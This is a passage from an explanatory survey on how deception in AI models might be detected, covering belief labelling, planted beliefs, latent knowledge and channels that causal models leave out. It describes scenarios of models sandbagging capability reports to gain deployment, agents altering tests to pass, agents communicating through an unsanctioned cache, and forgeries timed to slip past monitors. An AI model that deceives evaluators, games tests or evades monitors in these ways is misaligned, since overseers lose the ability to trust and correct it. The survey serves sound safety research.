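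Role-play is another difficulty, because researchers often produce deceptive answers by giving a model a part to play. In one example from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent who must conceal a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but also described its posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. Perhaps Gemini wasn't trying to deceive its reader, just as a novelist isn't when writing a liar's dialogue.

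Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt most likely had. It often named AI safety researchers or engineers, but seldom did so for prompts from real applications. When told that it could stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the character. These results suggest that Gemini could recognize the fiction, but asking who wrote a prompt may itself raise the suspicion that the scenario is fictional, so we can't be sure that Gemini had recognized this while answering the President.

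A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen and usually maintained this under questioning, though strong contrary evidence could change its answer. The effect was different when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. They conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. A researcher who compared this answer with Gemini's usual one would label it a lie, even though Gemini may have believed it. If Gemini did believe it, a lie detector that correctly did not flag the answer would be scored as wrong.

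The problem is worse for chatbots than for people or animals because a chatbot can usually act only by making more statements. If it says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, it may be unclear which it believes. An AI agent that writes code or uses other software also does things that can conflict with what it says.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Researchers who try to detect lies instead of strategic deception don't have to determine a model's motive, but they still have to determine what it believes. If engineers train a model to give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears, the model may believe the answers are wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. Role-play is also a problem, since it is unclear whether a line of fiction should count as a false statement.

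A model's written reasoning can provide better labels. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user and then does so, few people would dispute labelling the behaviour deceptive. But this method counts any deception that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning as honest behaviour. A detector could get a perfect score by recognizing the language of scheming in the reasoning, and still miss a model that plans to deceive without writing it down.

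Researchers can also look for deception that arises naturally, especially in agents doing complicated tasks. These cases are more realistic, but they have more possible explanations. For example, an agent that alters a test so that its code passes may be hiding a failure, or it may just have learned that altering tests earns rewards. Smith and colleagues still favour studying such cases because the behaviour does harm either way, and because a detector for a precisely described behaviour is easier to evaluate.

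A detector trained on simple cases may also work on strategic deception. Detectors for other properties have sometimes generalized surprisingly well. But without confirmed cases of strategic deception, nobody could show that the detector worked, and a company would be reluctant to withdraw a valuable model because of an alarm it had no reason to trust.

### Models with planted beliefs

The remaining option is to create a model whose beliefs we already know. Researchers write many documents set in a world where a false claim is true, then train a model on them in the hope that it will believe the claim. They can also train it to keep the belief secret.

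When researchers have put information into a model themselves, they can score an interpretability tool on that model because they know what it should find. Karvonen and colleagues scored their activation oracles this way. Such scores are useful for comparing tools, but they measure how well a tool recovers the information, and a model can contain information without believing it.

We therefore have to check that the planting worked. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Slocum and others found that this type of training sometimes fails to implant a belief, more often when the claim is implausible. A single check can mislead, because the result can depend on the type of question. Karvonen and colleagues' open models did well on open-ended questions about invented people but poorly on yes-or-no questions.

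A model that admits it lied as soon as someone asks is a poor substitute for a skilled deceiver, since a simple question would catch it. But if researchers train it to deny the belief under any questioning, they lose the easiest way to confirm that it has the belief.

One solution is to plant a belief that also affects the model's other behavior. Cywiński and others trained models to believe that the user was a man or a woman and never to reveal this directly. The belief still influenced the models' other answers, so the researchers had evidence of it even though the models didn't state it.

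This suggests a demanding test for any tool meant to read beliefs. Researchers could plant opposite beliefs in two copies of a model, train both to hide them, and confirm from the models' other behaviour that the planting worked. The tool would then have to tell the copies apart on topics not used to build it. A map that had memorized its examples should fail, as the maps for the random Pythia model did when the names changed.

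Passing would be good evidence that the tool reads something that guides the model's behaviour. It would not rule out role-play, because a model that consistently played someone who believed the user was a woman might give the same answers as a model that held the belief itself.

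## When the network's concepts do not match the definition's variables

Louis sets out to murder his uncle, but on the way he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Whether he intended the death depends on whether his model of the world represents the pedestrian and his uncle as one person or two. The calculation is clearer if Louis has a choice. Suppose he sees the pedestrian in time to brake, but drives on because braking would make him reach his uncle's house too late to find him at home. His utility is 1 if his uncle dies and 0 otherwise.

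| | Two people, as Louis believes | One person, as in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1 | 1 |
| Brake | 0 | 0 |
| Brake, with the pedestrian's death guaranteed | 0 | 1 |
| Does he intend the pedestrian's death? | No | Yes |

Louis sees and does the same thing in both columns. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In Louis's model, no arrow leads from the pedestrian's death to anything he cares about. Merging the two people into one variable creates such a path.

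A behavioural test has the same difficulty, because the tester has to choose how to describe the guaranteed outcome to Louis. He drives on if he hears that the pedestrian is about to die anyway, but brakes if he hears that his uncle is about to die anyway, even though the pedestrian is his uncle. A mismatch of this kind is one possible explanation of GPT-4's behaviour in the translation case. The behavioural test was attractive because it seemed to make the agent's own model unnecessary, but Ward and colleagues conclude that the observer's causal model has to correspond to the agent's.

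### An AI that misunderstands its test

An AI system can also be wrong about what its testers know and want. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) represents such cases with a collection of causal models. Each model describes a game and every player's beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. One model is the true one, and a player may assign it zero probability.

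In the example, an AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports its capabilities as high or low, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human is testing the AI's honesty and can see its real capabilities. She gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 if she doesn't deploy it.

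The AI thinks this is a test for dangerous capabilities. In its model, the human sees only the report, earns 1 for deploying a weak AI, and loses 5 for deploying a strong one. If the AI always reports low capabilities, the human in its model learns nothing from the report and expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying the AI, so she deploys it. The AI therefore always reports low capabilities. When its capabilities are high, the real human sees that the report is false and refuses to deploy the AI.

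Whether the AI counts as intending something again depends on the model. The AI expects 1 from its policy and 0.8 from honesty, but it would expect 1 from honesty too if deployment were guaranteed when its capabilities are high. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it therefore intends to secure deployment when its capabilities are high. In the true model, honesty earns 1 without any guarantee and the AI's policy earns 0.8, so the AI counts as intending nothing.

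Game theorists usually assume that all players' beliefs come from one shared set of initial probabilities. That is impossible here because those probabilities would have to rule out the true game. Foxabbott and colleagues also reject the ordinary Nash equilibrium here because it lets the human in the AI's imagined game act at random. They prefer to limit the number of layers of beliefs about beliefs and work out the best response at each layer, starting from the simplest.

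This is a good way to write down a disagreement once somebody knows what the AI believes. In the example, though, both models contain the same variables (capabilities, report and decision) and differ only in an arrow and some payoffs. Comparing two models is harder when their variables differ.

### Questions about variables the agent lacks

Definitions of deception refer to variables such as "what the user believes", but a network may have no such variable. For example, a sales chatbot might predict which replies lead to a purchase without representing the customer's beliefs. Or the network might have several such variables, such as one for what the customer will say and another for what the customer will do. It might also have a variable that matches the customer's beliefs in ordinary conversations but not in unusual ones. A probe for that variable could pass every test on ordinary conversations.

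Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Their definition of honesty doesn't settle this, because it requires the agent to report the most probable value, and a variable that isn't in the model has no probabilities.

Having no variable for something is different from having a variable whose value can't be observed. Astronomers worked out where Neptune was from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Neptune was a latent variable for them, and they could honestly give their best guess of its position. An astronomer a century earlier had no variable for Neptune and could only have said that he knew of no such planet. A language model that lacks a variable may not say so, because it can usually predict what a person would say and give that as its answer.

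Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave this problem much of its current form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, though they note that other researchers had raised similar concerns. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a security camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the AI must in some sense register the tampering, so Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter" that reads the AI's internals and answers questions about the diamond.

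In a simple case, the owner has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The AI has a variable for every point in space, which records what is there. The reporter can search the points for the diamond and check which of the owner's values applies. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that does this a *direct translator*. The alternative is a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator is a more general version of the human simulator.

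Christiano and colleagues test each training method by looking for a situation in which it would fail. One method searches for changes to people's own model of the world that would let them predict as well as the AI does, so that they could answer the questions themselves. It fails if the model that predicts best has no variables for diamonds or robbers. People could then predict the video very well, but could not use those predictions to find out about the diamond.

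They doubt that the AI will differ from us mainly in its physics, for instance by thinking about atoms where we think about solid objects. In another of their examples, which matters more for deception, an AI predicts society from its own principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about messy differences that people could not describe as a difference in level of detail.

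Favouring simple reporters may not lead training to the direct translator, because the translator becomes more complicated as the AI's model grows larger and stranger, while the human simulator's complexity depends only on the human model. Christiano and colleagues find it more promising to penalize slow reporters, because a translator can reuse work the AI has already done. Another option is to penalize reporters that rely on the last things the AI computes. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. A translator could report the theft as soon as the AI had worked it out, but a simulator would need the part of the predicted video that shows the rip. Such penalties make the human simulator less likely, but Christiano and colleagues found none that rules it out in every case.

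### Translating one model into another

An agent that replaces its own model of the world has a similar problem, because its goal may refer to things that are missing from the new model. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a map φ that gives, for each state s in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state t in the old one. The old utility function U₀ then yields a new one:

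$$U_1(s)=\sum_t \phi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t)$$

To choose the map, de Blanc also needs a second map in the opposite direction. If we translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold with the models swapped. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. A computer adjusts both maps to minimize the total disagreement.

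De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, so the goal carried over as we would expect. The new middle position corresponded to each of the two old inner positions with probability about one half.

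If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the agent would therefore get a utility of 1 there and about 0.5 in the middle. An agent can still decide where to stand using partial utilities, but a network state that counted as half a belief would be more of a problem for a safety definition, because the definitions of deception don't cover that case. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires complete probability tables for both models, and nobody has such a table for a language model.

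Matching predictions may not be enough to determine what each variable means. The corridor's two ends look different to the agent, and its actions distinguish left from right. Without these differences, a map that reversed the corridor would fit equally well and send the agent to the wrong end. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a translation between "Latin" and "English" concepts is formally consistent but pairs the Latin word for one with the English zero. A probe can reveal the mistake, but someone has to supply it with concepts whose meaning they already know.

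Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study linear translations, in which each human concept is a weighted sum of the AI's features. They want to learn what people value from feedback based on false beliefs. For example, in a 2017 experiment, people watching videos of a robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They rewarded the wrong behaviour, but their feedback was still good evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

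Suppose the AI has two features. The first is "grasping" plus "in front", and the second is "grasping" minus "in front". In both of these videos, the hand is in front of the ball but not grasping it.

| Video | What the person believes | AI's features for that belief | Score | AI's features for what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | The hand is grasping the ball | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, −1) |
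| From the side | The hand is in front of the ball | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −1) |

If we attach the scores to what happened, the same behaviour gets both 1 and 0. If we attach them instead to what the person believed, weights of ½ and ½ fit both. These weights give 0 for both videos when applied to what happened, so the AI gets no reward for putting its hand in front of the ball.

Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if one linear map Ψ does two things. It must turn the AI's description of any behaviour ξ into the description in human concepts, and turn the AI's simulation of what a person believes after an observation o into what the person really believes:

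$$\Psi\big(\hat\lambda(\xi)\big)=\lambda(\xi),\qquad \Psi\big(\hat\epsilon(o)\big)=\epsilon(o)$$

Here λ is the description of what happened, ε is the belief, and a hat marks the AI's version. The observations must also be varied enough to cover the features that can occur. Nobody needs to know Ψ or list the human concepts, as long as such a map exists.

The AI can have many more variables than the person. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and can press a button. The AI distinguishes 80 combinations of position and action, while a person who ignores rotations and reflections distinguishes only 11. Feedback from a single viewpoint can't distinguish some mirror-image positions, but this is harmless if we know the person values them equally.

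For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest using a large model's activations as the AI's features. They find *sparse autoencoders* encouraging because these re-express activations as a combination of a few features, many of which people can interpret. To simulate the person's beliefs, engineers might prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré consider this the most speculative part, because a model that imitates a person's answers may not represent the person's beliefs in the same way internally.

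### When a translation must exist

Lang and Forré assume that a suitable map exists. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee one. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses. Both variables must satisfy *mediation*, which means that once you know the variable's value, knowing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂.

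Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to being one. You can determine it from a sample of any part of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one part from a distant part.

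Redundancy is sufficient because anything that both observations reveal is information they share, and Bob's variable must contain all of that information. It is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, since once X₁ is known, observing it again adds nothing about X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ too.

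Few real variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They illustrate it with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

Now consider whether the first batch contains mostly heads. The second batch usually reveals this. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, both batches are practically certain to contain mostly heads. If it lands heads 51% of the time, about a quarter of batches contain mostly tails, so the second batch is a poor guide to the first. Averaged over all possible biases, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where 1 bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The theorem says that someone who knows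 the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{mediation}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{redundancy}}=0+2\times0.058\approx0.12\text{ bits}$$

An agent that thinks only about the bias has nearly all the information it needs to understand "mostly heads". But knowing that both batches were mostly heads doesn't determine the bias, because many different coins could produce that result. Even with that knowledge, 900 heads in the first batch would still lead us to expect about 900 in the second, so the majority fails mediation and is not a natural latent. If Alice and Bob both used natural latents, each could work out the other's.

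The theorem proves that the information is there, but the function that extracts it could be very complicated, and the results on unrestricted alignment maps show that we can learn little about a network from such a function. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions, but only about X₁ and X₂, which makes the requirement easier to satisfy. However, the AI guarding the diamond is most dangerous when it can predict the effects of tampering and its owner can't, and in those cases their predictions differ.

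### How far concepts converge

Wentworth and Lorell think that people and AI systems already share many concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers have found many features in neural networks that people can interpret, and engineers can often merge parts of different networks. *SEMASIA* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of the internal representations of vision models, notes that different models tend to represent the same inputs as similar, even across different types of data. It calls this convergence "inherently imperfect" because, unlike people, a network trained for a task doesn't need to communicate with others.

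*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that some concepts belong only to people, that others belong only to machines, and that concepts that seem shared would often turn out to differ. For example, a model's notion of whether a text is positive or negative is not quite the same as ours. It also warns that researchers are biased towards finding human concepts in networks, which weakens the evidence from interpretable features.

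Mismatches can also come from a concept that people lack. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines contradictions among familiar concepts that arise because another concept is missing. Suppose friendly replies are usually honest in ordinary conversation and usually dishonest in sales talk. Someone with no concept of sales talk couldn't find a consistent relationship between friendliness and honesty. Parisini and colleagues detected contradictions of this general kind in large models' representations, in both language and vision tasks. Adding the missing concept to an interpretable model made its concepts match the large model's more closely.

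The evidence for convergence is good enough to expect many ordinary concepts to translate. It is weaker for safety, because two models can match overall in which inputs they treat as similar and still differ on a rare case. For example, the concepts "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows the diamond in the vault" would apply to almost all the same inputs, but could differ if somebody tampered with the camera.

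### Which safety terms are likely to translate

Physical terms are the most promising. If a robot collides with a wall, its camera, its motion sensors and the damage to the wall can each reveal the collision. Several observations can also reveal the diamond's location as long as the sensors work. Once someone tampers with the camera, the video no longer reveals it, so redundancy fails for any pair of observations that includes the video. The owner would need two other observations that the AI had not affected.

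A user's belief may approximately meet the conditions if it affects many things the user says and does. A customer who thinks a laptop has had no battery problems might say so to a friend and also buy the laptop. But the customer's budget and taste also influence both actions, so the belief alone does not satisfy mediation. The theorem might apply to a larger variable that included the belief, budget and taste, but researchers would still have to separate the belief from the rest. A belief that the user never expresses or acts on also fails redundancy.

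An AI's intention to deceive probably meets the condition least well if the observations are its conversations. A system that deceives people only when the stakes are high will look honest in most conversations, so a typical conversation doesn't reveal the intention. Activations might be better observations if the intention leaves a trace in the network even while the system behaves honestly. Experiments would have to test whether it does, and each of two samples of activations would have to reveal the intention.

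De Blanc, Lang and Forré, and Wentworth and Lorell don't test their methods on a trained network. De Blanc uses a hand-written model of a corridor, Wentworth and Lorell do a calculation about a coin, and Lang and Forré leave experiments to others. Geiger and colleagues designed their work on BERT for another purpose, but it is relevant because the human concept they studied, whether one word implies another, was a function of the two words that BERT had stored, much as the diamond's location is a function of what is at each point in space.

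A direct test could start with a term such as "the customer believes the battery is safe". Researchers would first check that what customers write and what they buy each reveal the belief, and that little besides the belief connects the two. They would then look for a simple map from a trained model's activations to the belief, and test that map on customers whose purchases contradict what they write.

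## Actions and effects that the model leaves out

A check for deception can fail if the network acts through a channel that the causal model omits, even if every variable in the definition corresponds to something in the network. This follows from Ward and colleagues' theorem that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

The proof considers each half of the path separately. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome is the same under every policy. Guaranteeing it changes nothing, so it can't belong to the smallest set of outcomes that would make another policy just as good. If no path leads from the outcome to the agent's utility, guaranteeing the outcome doesn't affect that utility, so it can't belong to the set either.

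Ward and colleagues also prove a converse, that for any graph with such a path, some choice of equations makes the agent intend the outcome. A path therefore shows only that intention is possible, and the tester still has to compare the utilities. If there is no path, the agent cannot intend the outcome under the definition, and no calculation is needed. So if a tester leaves out the only path from an action to some harm, the agent counts as not intending that harm, even if it planned the harm carefully.

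This verdict is correct when the agent doesn't know about the path either, because intention depends on the agent's own model. It is wrong when the tester's model leaves out a path that the agent's model includes.

### The forged report

In the original war game, the target T sees only whether the signaller S defends or retreats, and attacks if S retreats. Suppose S can also forge a message from one of T's scouts, reporting that S is strong. T trusts its scouts, so after reading the report it does not attack, even if S retreats. S loses nothing by forging the report. The tester's model has no variable for it.

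| What S does when weak | For avoiding an attack | For its preferred action | Total when weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreats | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Defends, as a bluff | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Retreats and forges a report | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |

In all three rows, S defends when it is strong and earns 3.

Sahbane and colleagues' program tests every setting, but only in the model it receives. In that model, the forger passes because it defends when strong and retreats when weak, which is the honest policy that the program uses as its safe reference. The program would also calculate that T attacks the weak signaller and so has no false belief about it.

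Once the model includes the report, S counts as deceiving T. If T were guaranteed not to attack when S is weak, S would do as well by being honest as by forging, so S intends T not to attack. T acts as though it had seen that S was strong, when S is in fact weak. S forges only after seeing that it is weak, and would have defended if it had seen that it was strong, so it correctly believes that it is weak. The forger is therefore a clearer case of deception than the bluffer, which had no belief about its type under the behavioural test.

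Blocking the bluff also makes forgery more attractive. Forging earns a weak signaller 1 more than its next best option while S can still bluff, and 2 more once the check has ruled out bluffing. So if training rewards S for what really happens, the check strengthens the incentive to forge, which is the one act it can't detect. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem in systems that search a learned world model for the best action. The search can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, so a model that is accurate on average may still be wrong about the actions the system picks.

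The behavioural test of intention can miss the forgery too. Suppose testers guarantee that T won't attack a weak signaller. S no longer needs the report and stops forging it, but it still retreats. Testers who record only S's move would find no change in its policy and conclude that it had not been trying to prevent an attack. They would notice the difference only if they also recorded what T's scouts appeared to report, which they have no reason to do unless they have thought of forgery.

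T's behaviour can still reveal the forger. The tester's model predicts that T will attack after every retreat, but T doesn't attack. If T never makes mistakes, a single retreat without an attack proves that the model is wrong. Signallers are weak in one game out of ten, so the tester should see such a retreat in about ten games. If T fails to attack after 5% of retreats by mistake, one such case is little evidence against the model, but three in a row would happen by accident only one time in 8,000.

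A failed prediction doesn't reveal what the model is missing. T might have a new commander, or fewer soldiers than the tester thought.

### Allowing for more than the model can predict

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model in the guaranteed-safe design to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should *over-approximate* these effects, that is, allow for more than the system could really cause. For example, they suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours.

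This can protect against channels nobody has thought of, as long as their effects pass through a variable in the model. For example, if the model allows T to attack or hold back after any move, for any reason, it already covers the case where T holds back because of a forged report.

If the verifier has to allow for anything T might do, it can approve far fewer policies. T might decide wrongly and earn 0 whatever S does, so under a specification that guarantees T more than 0, the verifier would reject both the honest policy and the bluff. Allowing for a narrower set of behaviours would let the verifier approve more policies, but that set might exclude the behaviour that an unknown channel produces.

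A wider set also makes the model harder to refute. If the set includes targets that never attack, a retreat without an attack is no longer surprising, so the only sign of the forgery disappears. Designers could avoid this by using two models, a wide one to decide which policies are safe and a narrow one to decide which observations should raise an alarm.

### Closing the other channels

Designers can try to remove channels instead of modelling more of them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose releasing an AI's output only after the verifier has approved it. If S could send only the word "defend" or "retreat" to the outside world, it couldn't forge a report.

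They describe an extreme version of this, an AI that interacts only with a proof-checking program. It can only add formally proved facts to a library, and it is trained only on mathematics and computer science. Such a system could do much of the work of verifying other systems. But the same restriction would make a negotiator or a medical adviser useless, because those jobs consist of influencing people.

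A restriction also has to hold in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have compromised some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. One proposed remedy is to extend the specifications to cover the hardware, for example with devices that detect tampering and erase their secret keys. Designers then have much more to prove, and the proofs about the hardware rely on a model of physics.

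Designers may also believe they have closed a channel when they haven't. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with many AI agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They could all install software from a shared repository, and the permissions this required also let them leave messages in its cache for other agents to read.

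A causal model of the intended design would have had no arrow from one agent's actions to another's observations. Anyone using that model to check for intent would have concluded, by the path theorem, that no agent intended to influence the others.

A missing arrow can also undermine a calculation that seems unrelated to intention. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard engineering rule that if two safeguards fail independently, each at most once in n cases, they fail together at most once in n² cases. By this rule, two monitors that each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million. But if the model leaves out a cause that can defeat both monitors, they might both miss as many as one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the estimate.

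### Watching for failed predictions

Because a model may omit something despite these precautions, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if the model's predictions start to fail. Disabling the system may be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car in traffic, so they also want a backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings, so it should still work in some situations where the main model doesn't.

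They would also let developers approve a system for a limited time, after which it must pass the check again or stop. This shortens the period the verifier has to reason about, but it interrupts the system's work and requires repeated verification.

A more basic limitation of monitoring is that the alarm goes off only after the first failure. This may be acceptable in a war game that S and T play hundreds of times, but not if the first failure is a disaster. A signaller that understood the monitor could also forge so rarely that the extra cases looked like T's ordinary lapses.

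Designers can also state the conditions in which the model applies and require in the specification that the system stay within them. For example, our best physical theories are reliable in known domains, so a proof that relies on them should hold for a system that stays in those domains. The guarantee then covers only those conditions, and someone has to be able to tell when the system has left them.

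The system may change those conditions itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that once people are used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. A safety record from the first million miles could then stop being a good guide, even though the cars had not changed, because it would not include this effect of the cars on other drivers.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the probability that a world model is wrong at any step, given that it has been right so far, is at most ε. If a policy provably meets its specification according to the model, the probability that it really does so for n steps is at least

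$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

| Chance of error per step (ε) | Number of steps (n) | Guaranteed probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 37% |

These are lower limits, since a model can be wrong without causing harm. But the guarantee depends so strongly on ε that a designer needs good evidence for its value.

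The model's record provides some evidence about ε. If the model has predicted 1,000 steps without a mistake, and every step carries the same risk, we can be 95% confident that ε is below about 0.003. That bound guarantees only a 5% chance of getting through the next 1,000 steps without a mistake. The model would need about three million steps without a mistake to support a bound of 0.000001 with the same confidence.

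The risk from an unknown omission probably varies from step to step, though. The tester's model is always correct until S discovers that it can forge reports, after which the model is wrong whenever S is weak. So a long run of correct predictions might mean only that S has not discovered forgery yet.

Some economists and statisticians have tried to estimate the chance of novelty directly. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers a person who draws one object after another and can't describe any of them in advance. She can still have a view about whether the next object will be of a new kind. In a well-known rule that Schipper analyses, if k of her first m draws were new, the probability that the next one is new is

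$$\frac{\alpha k+\theta}{m+\theta}$$

A higher θ means that she expected more novelty from the start, and a higher α means that past novelties lead her to expect further novelties.

To apply this to a world model, suppose engineers have watched a system for 1,000 steps and seen it affect the world through 10 different channels. Let θ be 1. If α is 0, the probability that the next step reveals a new channel is about 0.1%, and the probability that no new channel appears in the next 1,000 steps is 50%. If α is 0.5, the same record gives a 0.6% probability of a new channel at the next step and a less than 2% probability of none in the next 1,000. Schipper shows how to work out α and θ from a person's choices, but these values describe what the person expects, which may differ from what the world contains.

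The rule also assumes that every draw happens in a similar way, so that the order of the results doesn't matter. A system that is learning which channels work violates this assumption. The person must also recognize a new kind of object when she draws one. A tester who mistakes the forged message for a real scout's report would not count it as a new kind.

### Players who are unaware of a move

Economists call this kind of ignorance *unawareness*. It differs from uncertainty because someone who is unaware of forgery has never considered it, and so has not assigned it a probability. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) studies how people's beliefs should change when they discover acts, consequences, or links between the two that they had not conceived of. The forgery would be a new act for the tester. The message board depended on a new link, because the designers knew that agents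 could use the repository but did not know that this let them communicate.

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, describe a simple game in which being unaware of a move changes a player's choice. Ann can stop, which gives both players 1, or pass the decision to Bob. Bob then has two moves. One gives Ann 2 and Bob 3, and the other gives Ann 0 and Bob 2. Bob prefers the first, so Ann does best to pass. But if she is unaware of that move, she expects to get 0 by passing, so she stops.

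In an ordinary Nash equilibrium of this game, Ann passes, even though she can't conceive of the move that would make passing worthwhile. Halpern and Rêgo therefore describe the game as the modeller sees it, along with each version that some player might believe in. Each player then chooses the best response in the game they think they are playing. Halpern and Rêgo prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists. The method can also represent doubts about what others know. If Ann knows both moves but thinks Bob may be unaware of the better one, she should pass only if the probability that he is unaware of it is at most one half.

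This describes the forged report well. S's version of the war game includes forgery and T's doesn't, so T has no reason to doubt its scout. But only someone who already knows about forgery could write down both versions. Halpern and Rêgo assume that the modeller is aware of every possible move, whereas a safety tester is more often unaware of some, as T is.

Halpern and Rêgo also allow for players who suspect they are missing something. Such a player can add a *virtual move* to stand for an unknown action and guess what would follow it. For example, a country might seek peace because it believes its enemy has some new weapon, even if it can't imagine what the weapon is. They compare this to a chess program that looks a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the resulting position is.

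A tester could give S a virtual move in the same way. The result would depend on the payoff the tester guesses for the unknown act, since a weak S that can't bluff earns 1 from honesty and would prefer any act worth more. But S can never earn more than 3, so an unknown act can add at most 2 to a weak S's payoff, and a strong S that defends honestly has nothing to gain because it already earns 3. The tester could therefore concentrate on situations in which the approved policy earns far less than the best possible payoff. For a similar reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which would reduce the pressure to look for something better. For a trained network, though, the tester would first have to know what the network values.

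Once someone discovers the omitted act, they have to revise their beliefs. Karni and Vierø's rule is that the relative odds of events the person already knew about should stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes this as

$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)}=\frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)}$$

where π₀ and π₁ are the person's probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any two events that they could already describe.

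Suppose T learns that forgery is possible. The odds that S is strong rather than weak should remain 9 to 1. Since only a weak signaller would forge, T should divide the 10% for "weak" between those that forge and those that don't, but the rule doesn't determine the shares. T could misapply the rule by treating forgery as a third case alongside "strong" and "weak". If it gave forgery 5% and scaled down the other two, the total probability of a weak signaller would rise to 14.5%, although T has learned nothing about how common weak signallers are.

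Discoveries often come with evidence. If T learns about forgery by catching S with a forged report, it also learns that S is weak. *Unforeseen Evidence* therefore generalizes the rule by combining growth in awareness with ordinary updating on evidence.

Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the theory to people who expect to make discoveries. Such a person has beliefs about how likely they are to encounter unknown consequences, and assigns a utility to consequences they can't yet describe. A tester could use this to set aside some probability for omitted channels and decide consistently when to deploy a system. But the theory derives these beliefs from the tester's own choices, so it can't determine whether the chance of an unmodelled effect at each step is 0.001 or 0.000001. Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee would be 37% in the first case and 99.9% in the second.
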